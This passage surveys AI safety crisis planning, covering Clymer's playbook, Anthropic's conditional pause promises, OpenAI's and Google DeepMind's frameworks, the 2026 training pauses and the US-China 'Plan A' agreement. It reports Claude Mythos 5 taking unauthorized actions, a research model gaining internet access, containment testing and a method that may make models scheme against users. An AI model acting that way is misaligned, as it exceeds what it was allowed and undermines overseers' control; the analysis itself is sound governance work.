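The company in front also changes. In 2025, a reader commenting on Clymer's playbook assumed that OpenAI, not Anthropic, was in the lead. By late 2025 and early 2026, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, nearly all insiders agreed that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered, particularly coding agents (AI systems that write software with little supervision).

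If Plan C is the best available plan, it makes sense for safety researchers to join the likely leader, as many had already done. During the pause, the company would need people who could direct AI safety research and judge the quality of the results. Before then, a careful company near the front can fund a lot of research and try out safety practices that others can copy. Its staff also gain experience that may later make them influential in government or at other companies.

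Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* describes one such move. In November 2025, Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Carlsmith thought this might be the most useful work available, but was explicitly uncertain, and continued to support restraint in developing more capable AI.

An April 2026 post in the series *Have we already lost?* argues that Anthropic now employs most of the AI safety field's talent, weighted by skill. In 2024, Anthropic was probably already the largest employer by this measure, but it had less than half of the total.

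The post doesn't treat the concentration of AI safety talent at Anthropic as clearly bad, because if the plan is for Anthropic to win and then use its lead to try safer approaches, the talent has to be there. But the field then shares Anthropic's mistakes. The company could be wrong about important safety questions, or convince itself that whatever helps its profits and status is right. It could also have more talented people than it can use well. The post describes it as unfortunate that the AI safety community "does not really have an independent existence outside of Anthropic".

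A commenter called this an exaggeration, because there are many other safety organisations. Another suggested a weaker version, that only Anthropic and its close partners can do much to change events. They thought even this was false for policy, forecasting and public opinion, but plausible for technical research. In a further comment, someone explained that technical researchers might want to work inside a company because most of the worrying behaviour doesn't appear in small models, and because outsiders risk repeating work that a company has done but not published.

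None of them offered a count. In a separate forum discussion, one person estimated that Anthropic had more than half of the effective altruism movement's safety talent, and said the estimate came from personal spreadsheets. Any such figure depends on who counts as a safety researcher and how much extra weight skilled researchers get, so the claim of a majority is a rough judgment. The last part of the series, *Have we already lost?* (2026), still answers no.

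Concentrating researchers at the expected leader makes a wrong guess about who will lead harder to correct. If Google overtook Anthropic a month before the critical moment, most of the people prepared to make use of a pause would be working for the company in second place. Some could change jobs, but they would need time to learn the new company's systems and win its managers' trust. Plan D relies on about ten people at each company, which favors spreading them out. A few dozen researchers could staff such teams at Anthropic's main American competitors, if those companies would hire them and listen to them.

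The leading company may also be less careful than the plan assumes. Until models are truly dangerous, any company can argue that it has to move fast now to have influence later, so outsiders can't easily tell a sincere company from one making excuses. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites ratings by SaferAI, which assesses companies' safety practices. Anthropic has the highest overall score, at 35 percent, while a company that combined the best practices found in the industry would score 59 percent. Anthropic has also loosened its scaling policy, its rules on when to hold back a model. It may be more careful than its competitors, but that is weak evidence that it would give up four months of a six-month lead.

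### Clymer's playbook in second place

Some plans are less strict about whether the careful company is in front. Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote *The Checklist* (2024) for "Anthropic (or another similarly positioned AI developer)". Clymer's playbook is for a fictional company called Magma, which in early 2025 is within a few months of the frontier but needn't be in front. Magma's only aim is to prevent extreme catastrophes, such as AI systems or a small group of people seizing power from democratic governments. Clymer assumes that automating AI research will be possible within three years.

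Clymer argues that until AI roughly triples the speed of AI software research, Magma should let safety work slow its model development by no more than about 5 percent. Clymer admits that this sounds reckless, but reasons that models at this stage probably can't cause an extreme catastrophe and that competitors wouldn't stop if Magma did. Better models would also bring in money, chips and influence that Magma could use later. Magma should spend most of its safety budget on preparing for later models, especially by warning people about the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and improving security.

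After that point, Clymer sees three options for Magma. It could hand its research over to AI, join a long pause with its competitors, or deliberately fall behind, which Clymer calls "self-destruction". It should always choose the pause if one looks achievable. If not, the choice between the other two depends mainly on whether a competitor is likely to leave Magma far behind.

If Magma is a close second, its plan changes little. It should stay in the race because it can get more chips and do relevant safety research there, and it can drop out later. If it is six months behind, it has to hurry, because the leader may be about to take people out of the research process altogether. The leader's models could then improve so quickly that Magma would have only a few months left to influence what happened. Clymer suggests that in this case Magma might stop improving its own models, move the chips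 and staff to safety, and press governments to intervene.

Much of the preparation would still be useful to a company in second place. It could publish evidence of dangerous behaviour, share its methods for getting reliable safety research out of AI, and keep talking with competitors about when they should all slow down. These all work better if the company starts before it knows who will be ahead. Its example would have less influence, though, as Amodei concedes about Anthropic's own strategy.

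Magma's security precautions would help less, because they don't protect the leader's model and a thief can target whichever leading company has the weakest defences. Clymer therefore favours measures that other companies can adopt, such as protections built into AI chips.

Magma would lose the chance to build trustworthy AI researchers first and have them help protect the world from the less careful systems that followed. To regain some of that influence, it could ask for access to the leader's internal models or merge with the leader. Clymer lists both options, but they depend on the leader's consent.

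The advice to move at nearly full speed would still apply if Magma were in second place. This is a strength, but also a weakness, because a company that had just lost the lead could use the advice to justify racing to get it back. But Clymer ties the advice to what AI can do rather than Magma's rank, so the company would have to reconsider at the same level of capability, whether it was first or third.

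Deliberately falling behind might achieve little if nobody followed. Clymer hopes the sacrifice would make Magma's warnings more credible, since officials might otherwise suspect a trailing company of trying to hold back the leader. One reader of *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* guessed there was a 15 percent chance that the other major players would listen if OpenAI, which the reader considered the leader, shut down because its AI had done something extremely dangerous that it couldn't contain. The reader expected everyone to ignore the same decision by Anthropic, xAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek. Another commenter thought a company in that position should stay open and spend everything it had left on safety research and lobbying.

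## Company promises that depend on who is ahead

In its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI before it did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. Its example of when the promise would apply, quoted by Euronews (2026), was a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

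Clymer's fictional company, Magma, would decide at the time whether to drop out, whereas OpenAI had committed in advance. But OpenAI would still have judged whether the other project was close enough and shared its values, so managers who didn't want to help could have found a reason not to.

Crisis planners should no longer count on OpenAI's promise to step aside and join forces with the leader. In April, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out OpenAI's values afresh without mentioning stepping aside, as Euronews noted. *Their principles*, a critical blog post, complains that OpenAI dropped the promise altogether instead of amending it. This omission doesn't formally withdraw the promise, but OpenAI's view of competition also seems to have changed. On November 30, the company wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition drives progress, gives people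 choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. If OpenAI believes this, it has less reason to join forces with the leader.

### From a promise to pause to a conditional one

Anthropic's promises are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, first published in 2023. The summary in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Under that commitment, Anthropic would have to stop and wait if the safeguards weren't ready.

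In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses development to build safeguards while the others continue without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

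Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that can automate AI research, it plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which a developer should be able to argue that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic won't promise to meet this standard alone, but it has promised to aim for it when its competitors are far behind or equally careful.

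### Ahead, level and behind

These promises are in Appendix A of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, keeps the February wording of the three commitments.

Anthropic's strictest promise applies if it is ahead, meaning that it has developed, or will soon develop, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". In that case, it promises to require "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" and to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has one. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This resembles Plan C, in which a leading company uses its lead to work on safety, but Anthropic doesn't specify how many months of its lead it would use.

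If Anthropic is level with others, its promise depends on how careful they are. The promise applies only if there is "strong evidence" that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable frontier model can make a strong safety argument of its own. Anthropic will then "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", as far as it can tell, and delay its own work until it does. One careless competitor would release Anthropic from this promise. The competitors could include Chinese companies whose internal safety work Anthropic can't see.

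Appendix A has no commitment specifically for a company that is behind. The promise to match careful competitors would still apply if every company at or near the threshold was careful. Otherwise, Anthropic would have only a weaker commitment, called "general upleveling", which applies whatever its rank. When a competitor adopts a significantly better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to do equally well, but it "will not necessarily delay AI development and deployment" in the meantime.

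| Anthropic's position | Competitors with highly capable models, now or soon | Has Anthropic promised to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly ahead | None | Yes, until it can argue that the risk is contained or it no longer believes its lead is significant |
| Level or behind | All have strong safety measures | Yes, until it matches them |
| Level or behind | At least one has weak safety measures | No |
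| Unsure | Unknown | No |

In April, Anthropic clarified that it might pause even in circumstances where it hasn't promised to, and the latest version of its policy adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. These statements give outsiders a hint of its intentions, but no condition they could check.

Even the strictest promise, Anthropic's, doesn't define "soon" or "significant lead". Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model in January and expects OpenAI to have one in April. If three months counts as "soon", Anthropic isn't ahead under Appendix A and has no duty to delay on that ground. Since Amodei thinks American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, the promise could easily never apply.

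### When a model is "highly capable"

Anthropic has tied "highly capable" to a threshold for automating AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, automated research is plausibly a substantial part of the reason, and further acceleration is likely.

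Doubling the speed means making two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much compute each year and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. At double speed, the gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year. This is much harder to reach than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice as much research doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress.

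Anthropic has revised this threshold since February. In April it clarified that the threshold refers to the speed of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it decided that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if AI tools made that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. It said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". Each revision may have good reasons behind it, but Anthropic has been changing the trigger for its own promises as it gets closer to reaching that trigger.

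Anthropic's models were already very close to the threshold in the summer. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked this against a private version of the report and concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

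On November 10, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had now met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing was about the company's direction and the earlier statement was about a single model.

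But it is unclear whether Appendix A applies, because it requires Anthropic to be delivering a highly capable model imminently, and the filing doesn't identify the future models it refers to or give dates for them. Even if they are imminent, Anthropic has a duty to delay as the leader only if it also has clear evidence that nobody else will soon catch up.

### A company that judges its own lead

A company that promised to stop regardless of what its competitors did might have to choose between breaking its promise and letting a more reckless competitor take the lead. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development. A company gives up less by making a conditional promise, so it is more likely to keep it.

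A conditional promise can help competitors reassure one another. Suppose three companies each promise to match the others' safety measures if the others are careful. All three are bound if each can show that it is careful, but a company that keeps its safety work secret releases the other two, even if that work is excellent. The promises therefore give careful companies a reason to publish evidence of their safety work, which is how Anthropic hopes to avoid an inadvertent "race to the bottom".

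GovAI, an AI governance research group, accepts much of this reasoning in its assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks a company should be honest about its constraints rather than retain promises it won't follow in practice. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Some readers of the earlier policy felt that if the promise had always depended on competitors, Anthropic should have said so at the time.

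The more practical objection is that Anthropic decides for itself whether it is ahead. It concedes that it often "will not have enough information to determine that the relevant scenario applies". The standards of evidence also favour carrying on, because Anthropic needs clear evidence of a lead before its strictest promise applies but can drop the promise as soon as it stops believing the lead is significant. During an expensive pause, its managers would have a strong motive to decide that the lead was no longer significant, and they could reasonably point out that competitors keep some of their best models secret.

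Anthropic has added some checks. If it decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it has to report how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to warn the public. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also oversees the company, must both approve. Outside experts must review any risk report that covers highly capable models and leaves important information out of the public version.

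METR was willing to disagree publicly with Anthropic, which suggests that outside review can be useful. But Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models from what METR could publish, saying the information could speed up other developers. Readers therefore can't check the kind of evidence Anthropic relied on in November. Reviewers also can't overrule Anthropic's view of who is ahead.

If a company's strictest promise applies only when it is first, theargument for becoming first is also stronger, and Amodei admits that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic could set a good example from second place instead. Anthropic could do that, but it would be promising less under Appendix A than if it were first.

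### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's two main American competitors have also made their safety rules depend on other developers, though on those developers' safeguards rather than their rank. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and determine that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI was still using the framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the company's first model with critical cyber capabilities.

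Google DeepMind was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

OpenAI starts with a fixed standard that it may lower, while Anthropic starts with a more modest one that it promises to raise under certain conditions. Both approaches have a similar weakness for a crisis planner, because the promises would be weakest when the leader was most dangerous. If a careless company took the lead, Anthropic would no longer have to match its careful competitors, OpenAI could relax its requirements, and Google DeepMind could decline to adopt some of its own measures.

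### The pauses of 2026

Two companies paused some training in 2026 without waiting to be clearly ahead. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in the summer. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions.

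OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During this pause, the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, the company's strongest models keep testing the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

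These pauses are some evidence against the fear that a careful company can't stop alone. But they were short, and OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped at around the same time in the summer, so neither had long to pull ahead while the other was stopped. The pauses also followed incidents, so managers had a specific problem to fix and a natural point to resume.

Anthropic's next delay had no such trigger. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company could wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it has also paused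 the general release of new advanced models. Amodei presented Anthropic's new measures as voluntary first steps towards the laws the company wants, not as requirements of Appendix A.

The delay will probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model puts the effect at a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. That is about 5 to 7 percent of the six-week delay, because Anthropic's other research continues. The estimate doesn't measure how much safer the next model might be after six more weeks of work on security and alignment.

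Another of Anthropic's measures could matter more. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout an intelligence explosion would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They use the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland, so their result isn't independent confirmation. The delay is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

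Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If only six more generations of Claude followed once self-improvement took off, as he assumes for illustration, the waits would add up to 84 days, even if all capabilities research stopped during each one. Lifland views the experiment more favourably, partly because it lets Anthropic practise a method it might later use for longer.

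Neither measure requires anything like the sacrifice in Plan C. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise doesn't depend on who is ahead, though Anthropic would again judge whether the condition had been met.

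## The case for planning around two nearly equal powers

A company that pauses can't make its competitors pause, and a president who stops every American company can't stop the Chinese ones. Some planners therefore want the United States and China to restrain each other's AI development. Such a plan suits two countries that are nearly equal in AI, but it doesn't require knowing which one is ahead.

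Planning around two nearly equal powers is attractive mainly because it reduces the harm from misjudging who is ahead. Estimates of the American lead differ by months, and a company that believes it is six months ahead when it is only three months ahead can ruin its own plan by pausing. Such a mistake does much less harm if both countries stop at the same level of capability and each can check that the other has stopped.

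The most detailed plan of this kind is *AI 2040*, which AI Futures Project released in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. It is written as a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group calls its proposal Plan A, which is also the name of the safest rung of Greenblatt's ladder.

### The case against a race

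Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal only once the United States had clearly won. But a government trying to win alone may hand control to AI systems it doesn't yet trust, because those systems could build a decisive military advantage sooner. China may notice and escalate, at worst into a world war. Racing also concentrates power at home, since leaders can claim that they must keep the best models to themselves for strategic reasons and that outside scrutiny would slow the country down.

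Even if both sides avoid these dangers and negotiate later, an agreement will be harder to write because each will have spent years making chips that the other never counted. This argument for an early deal should matter even to someone who expects the United States to win, because Aschenbrenner's own deal would also need inspectors.

Plan A's answer to Aschenbrenner's worry about secret cheating is to make a hidden project so slow that it wouldn't be worth the risk.

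### How Plan A keeps two rivals level

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, explains the method in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). It starts with chips:

1. The two governments take joint control of new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few manufacturers, such as TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China, can make them. They may sell only to licensed customers, and both countries send inspectors.
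2. The governments find the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and sales records lead to many of the rest. AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5 percent of them.
3. Owners move the chips to licensed data centres, where the other country's auditors can see what the chips are doing. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to get ready.

If a country had ten million chips, the missing 1.5 percent would be 150,000. AI Futures Project assumes the worst case, in which a government hides all of these and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. It calculates that the secret project would still need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

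If the same percentage of each country's chips is missing, the country with more chips has more of them hidden. If the United States had five times as many chips as China, its missing 1.5 percent would equal 7.5 percent of China's stock. On this measure, the country with more compute, currently the United States, is better placed to cheat.

With the chips under control, the two countries set a shared ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling models. In the mid-2030s, capability stops rising at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Guards and monitoring keep AIs at this level inside secure data centres, where they work on alignment. Governments do not trust AI with the final say over things like nuclear weapons until around 2040.

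The delay can't last much longer than that, because agreements break down. Astral Codex Ten cites the last nuclear arms treaty between Russia and the United States, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. The hidden chips also become more dangerous with time. Eventually, better algorithms and hardware could let someone train a dangerous model on a university department's equipment, and then inspectors would have no hope of finding every project.

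The two governments decide what to restrict by looking at each other's work. Under what Plan A calls "total research transparency", nearly everything one AI researcher can see, such as training code, is open to everyone, and outsiders can run the same experiments. Model weights (a model's trained parameters) and customer data stay protected. If one country objects to something in the other's research, the two discuss it and might ban it.

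A METR employee explains on the blog Planned Obsolescence how far this is from current practice. When METR studied the risk of companies losing control of their models, it had to tie each question to misalignment in advance and couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. For months, only a tiny group within METR could discuss all the answers. The employee's friend compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

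Plan A also spreads the benefits. Everyone in the world can use the new models, and other countries that follow the rules get data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. Even economic growth needs limits if the two powers are to stay level. Suppose the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese by 100 percent. Starting from the same size, after ten years the American economy would be larger by a factor of

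(2.5 ÷ 2)^10 ≈ 9.3.

The two countries therefore confine growth driven by AI to special zones that all parties can monitor.

Finally, governments keep some ability to reverse course. The deal begins with a temporary shutdown, and regulators can ban a technique after companies have started using it. One commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement also mentions a proposal to put data centres in Mongolia, where China could bomb them. But removing data centres is much easier than removing a published training method, because researchers will still know the method after a government bans it.

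### If China is ahead, or a third country catches up

Most of these measures would work much the same way with China in front. A wide gap or a third contender causes more trouble.

| Part of Plan A | China slightly ahead | Either country a year ahead | A third country catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking and monitored data centres | Works | Works | Works if that country accepts inspectors or needs chips from inspected factories |
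| Shared ceiling, to buy time | Works | Works, but the leader gives up much more | Fails if that country ignores the ceiling |
| Total research transparency | Works, but the United States learns more than China does | Quickly erases the leader's advantage in methods | Helps that country catch up, even if it shares nothing |
| Spreading models and benefits | Works | Works | Gives that country less reason to compete |
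| Ability to go back | Works for chips, but not for published methods | The same | Works only if its data centres are within reach too |

With a one-year gap, the two countries could set the ceiling at the follower's level, and the leader would have to shut down the systems it had built in the past year. Or they could set it at the leader's level and let the follower catch up, which would happen quickly because all the leader's research would be in the open. The leader loses its advantage either way, so it would agree only if it feared AI more than it valued being first.

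Who is ahead also affects who wants the deal. AI Futures Project thinks China would plausibly accept partly because it is losing and an enforced tie would improve its position. If China took the lead, the same reasoning would make the US keen and China reluctant. Plan A's inspections depend little on which country leads, but its explanation of why both would sign assumes that China is behind. Signing an agreement while the two were nearly level, or while neither was sure of its position, would avoid much of this problem.

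### An agreement to halt

Plan A lets AI advance as fast as seems safe. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted an agreement that would instead halt dangerous advances until development could go ahead without catastrophic risks. People would keep today's safe applications in the meantime.

The United States and China would lead the coalition. It would restrict dangerous research and cap the computation that developers could use to train a model, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). The drafters expect little trust between the parties, so inspectors would track AI chips and verify their use, much as in Plan A.

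A cap on computation is easier to apply evenly than a ceiling on capability, because inspectors can count operations without deciding whose model is more capable. The cap would apply equally whether China or the United States was ahead. But a fixed cap gets weaker as algorithms improve, since developers can get more capability out of the same computation. This is a good reason to restrict research as well, though research is much harder to inspect than a data centre.

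Plan A tries to draw other countries in by rewarding them. A coalition that offers no new, more powerful models has less to reward them with and would probably have to rely more on pressure. Its members would control nearly all production of advanced chips, so they could refuse to supply a state that stayed outside. That would put little pressure on a state that already had a large stock of chips or found a far more efficient way to train models.

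*AI 2040* includes a slower alternative, called Plan S, which aims to gain more than 25 years. One commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to go further and destroy the chip factories and the machines that make the most advanced chips. If the agreement then collapsed, rebuilding the industry and training cutting-edge AI again might take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate another agreement.

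The group replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried about secret projects. It argued that a government hiding 100,000 chips wouldn't gain much in a world full of monitored data centres, but if the world had given up advanced computing, that government could make its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient during long negotiations. The commenter thought spies would probably uncover such a project, and that countries willing to blow up their own factories would then bomb it. The commenter also understood that most chips fail after about five years, so the project would run out of them.

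### Would Washington offer a tie?

Plan A needs an American government that can set terms, first for its own companies and then for China. Planned Obsolescence is enthusiastic about research transparency but acknowledges that the government would have to strong-arm some of the world's most powerful companies into giving up extremely valuable secrets. The United States would also lose much of its lead over China. It would probably lose some of its compute advantage, because Plan A also regulates compute.

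The current US administration's statements suggest that it doesn't want parity with China. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called a technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

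AI Futures Project defends Plan A as a recommendation. The writers chose to make the Americans in the story wise, while other countries act in their own interests, including by trying to thwart the United States. Alexander hopes the plan will be ready to use when a crisis changes what politicians will consider. He also wants people to treat it as a minimum standard and to ask anyone with a different policy whether theirs would lead to a better outcome.

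This is a fair reply to someone who finds the plan politically unlikely, but it helps less if a crisis makes politicians want something else. A reader of AI Futures Project's blog found it odd that the government never takes over the AI companies, since the public dislikes them and the legal authority exists. The reader doubted that a president who thought superintelligence was dangerous enough to justify a deal with China would leave it to private companies. Transparency and inspections could still work after a takeover, but fewer independent companies would be left to notice if the government cheated.

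American bargaining power also depends on chips. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in building its own supply. If he is right, the United States will still have chips to bargain with even if a Chinese model takes the lead. That bargaining power would shrink once Huawei and SMIC could meet China's needs.

### More than two powers

Astral Codex Ten describes bringing other countries into the deal as a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because none of them can do much with AI. That argument is more convincing for chips than for algorithms. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use. Academics start to suspect that the model has become smarter as well. The American regulator, which has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, raises the matter with its Indian counterpart.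 By the time the two regulators make any progress, European developers and two American companies seem to have copied the method.

A month later, tests suggest that the method may make models more likely to scheme against their users. By then, removing it requires world leaders to threaten one another over a technical score. The commenter expects this kind of regulation to slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two, and thinks whoever bends the rules will gain an advantage.

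The AI Futures Project has partly accepted the point. According to another commenter, a member of the group said on a podcast that "the load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown" has to come from regulation, because transparency alone won't discourage new discoveries enough. Some critics would go further and ban researchers from sharing breakthroughs at all. The group replied that such a ban would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but was open to it if governments had the will and could limit the harm.

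A ban on sharing would create a different problem if researchers found a way to build superintelligence with very few chips. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories and kept the method secret from everyone else, either government could use it without the other knowing, as one commenter pointed out. The agreement would survive only if each government was frightened enough to hold back on its own.

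### Reasons to cheat

One commenter thinks the incentives are wrong even with just two countries, because each can gain power by secretly going a little above whatever limit would be best for both. Greater fear of AI would make them choose a lower limit, but they would still be tempted to exceed it. Someone replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it. The commenter accepted this, but noted that the agreement would then depend on honour and transparency rather than fear of AI.

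Plan A doesn't remove the temptation to cheat, but it makes cheating less rewarding. A cheat would have to hide its project for over a decade, while its rival could legally use the best permitted models. The follower also has less to gain from cheating than it would in a race, because it gets the leader's research anyway. The leader is tempted instead to hide its best methods just before the sharing starts. Inspectors can count chips, but they may never learn of a method that a company left out of its files.

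The case therefore depends heavily on the estimate that a hidden project would need more than ten years. If cheaper training methods cut that to three, the follower would have a strong reason to start one, and the leader would have good grounds to suspect that it had.

### The channels that exist now

The United States and China have not agreed to anything close to Plan A, but they have official talks on AI. Earlier talks, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted US export controls lifted.

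Two years of silence followed, until Trump visited China in May 2026 and the two presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, 2026). Officials held the first session in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent proposed an incident alert system at that month's talks. Chip export controls were not on the agenda, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

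After Xi's visit to Washington later in September, both governments confirmed three sets of arrangements:

- A regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next session due in November. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, keeps the older term. Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.
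- A direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.
- Faster work on military crisis communications, which CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports alongside the AI agreements. These could matter if one side mistook an AI accident for an attack.

The incident channel is the most useful of these for a crisis plan, and it doesn't depend on who is ahead. A Chinese official could use it to report a dangerous Chinese model, which would partly fill the gap in an American plan that starts with a call from OpenAI. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported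 that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government that is slightly behind might also hesitate to report an accident that revealed its progress.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows that they remain far apart on anything broader.

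Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Plan A would require the two governments to run the chip supply together, but the US government currently keeps chips out of the AI talks and uses its control over them to stay ahead of China.

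## The case for preparing for a Chinese lead

The United States could lose its lead even if it keeps its export controls and reaches no agreement with China. If the most capable model were Chinese, an American president couldn't order its developer to stop, and might learn of a problem late. Washington would have to defend the country against the model while trying to influence decisions in Beijing. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead is unlikely, and is working to prevent it, can still want to prepare for it.

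### Planning for second place

An essay in Foreign Affairs (2025) argues that Washington should keep trying to win, but should also plan for a future in which it loses or Chinese models become as popular as American ones. As a warning, it cites 5G mobile networks, where the United States struggled to offer affordable products while China pulled ahead. The main outcome to avoid, it argues, is a stronger rival combined with an American AI industry that can't build on the rival's models when it needs to.

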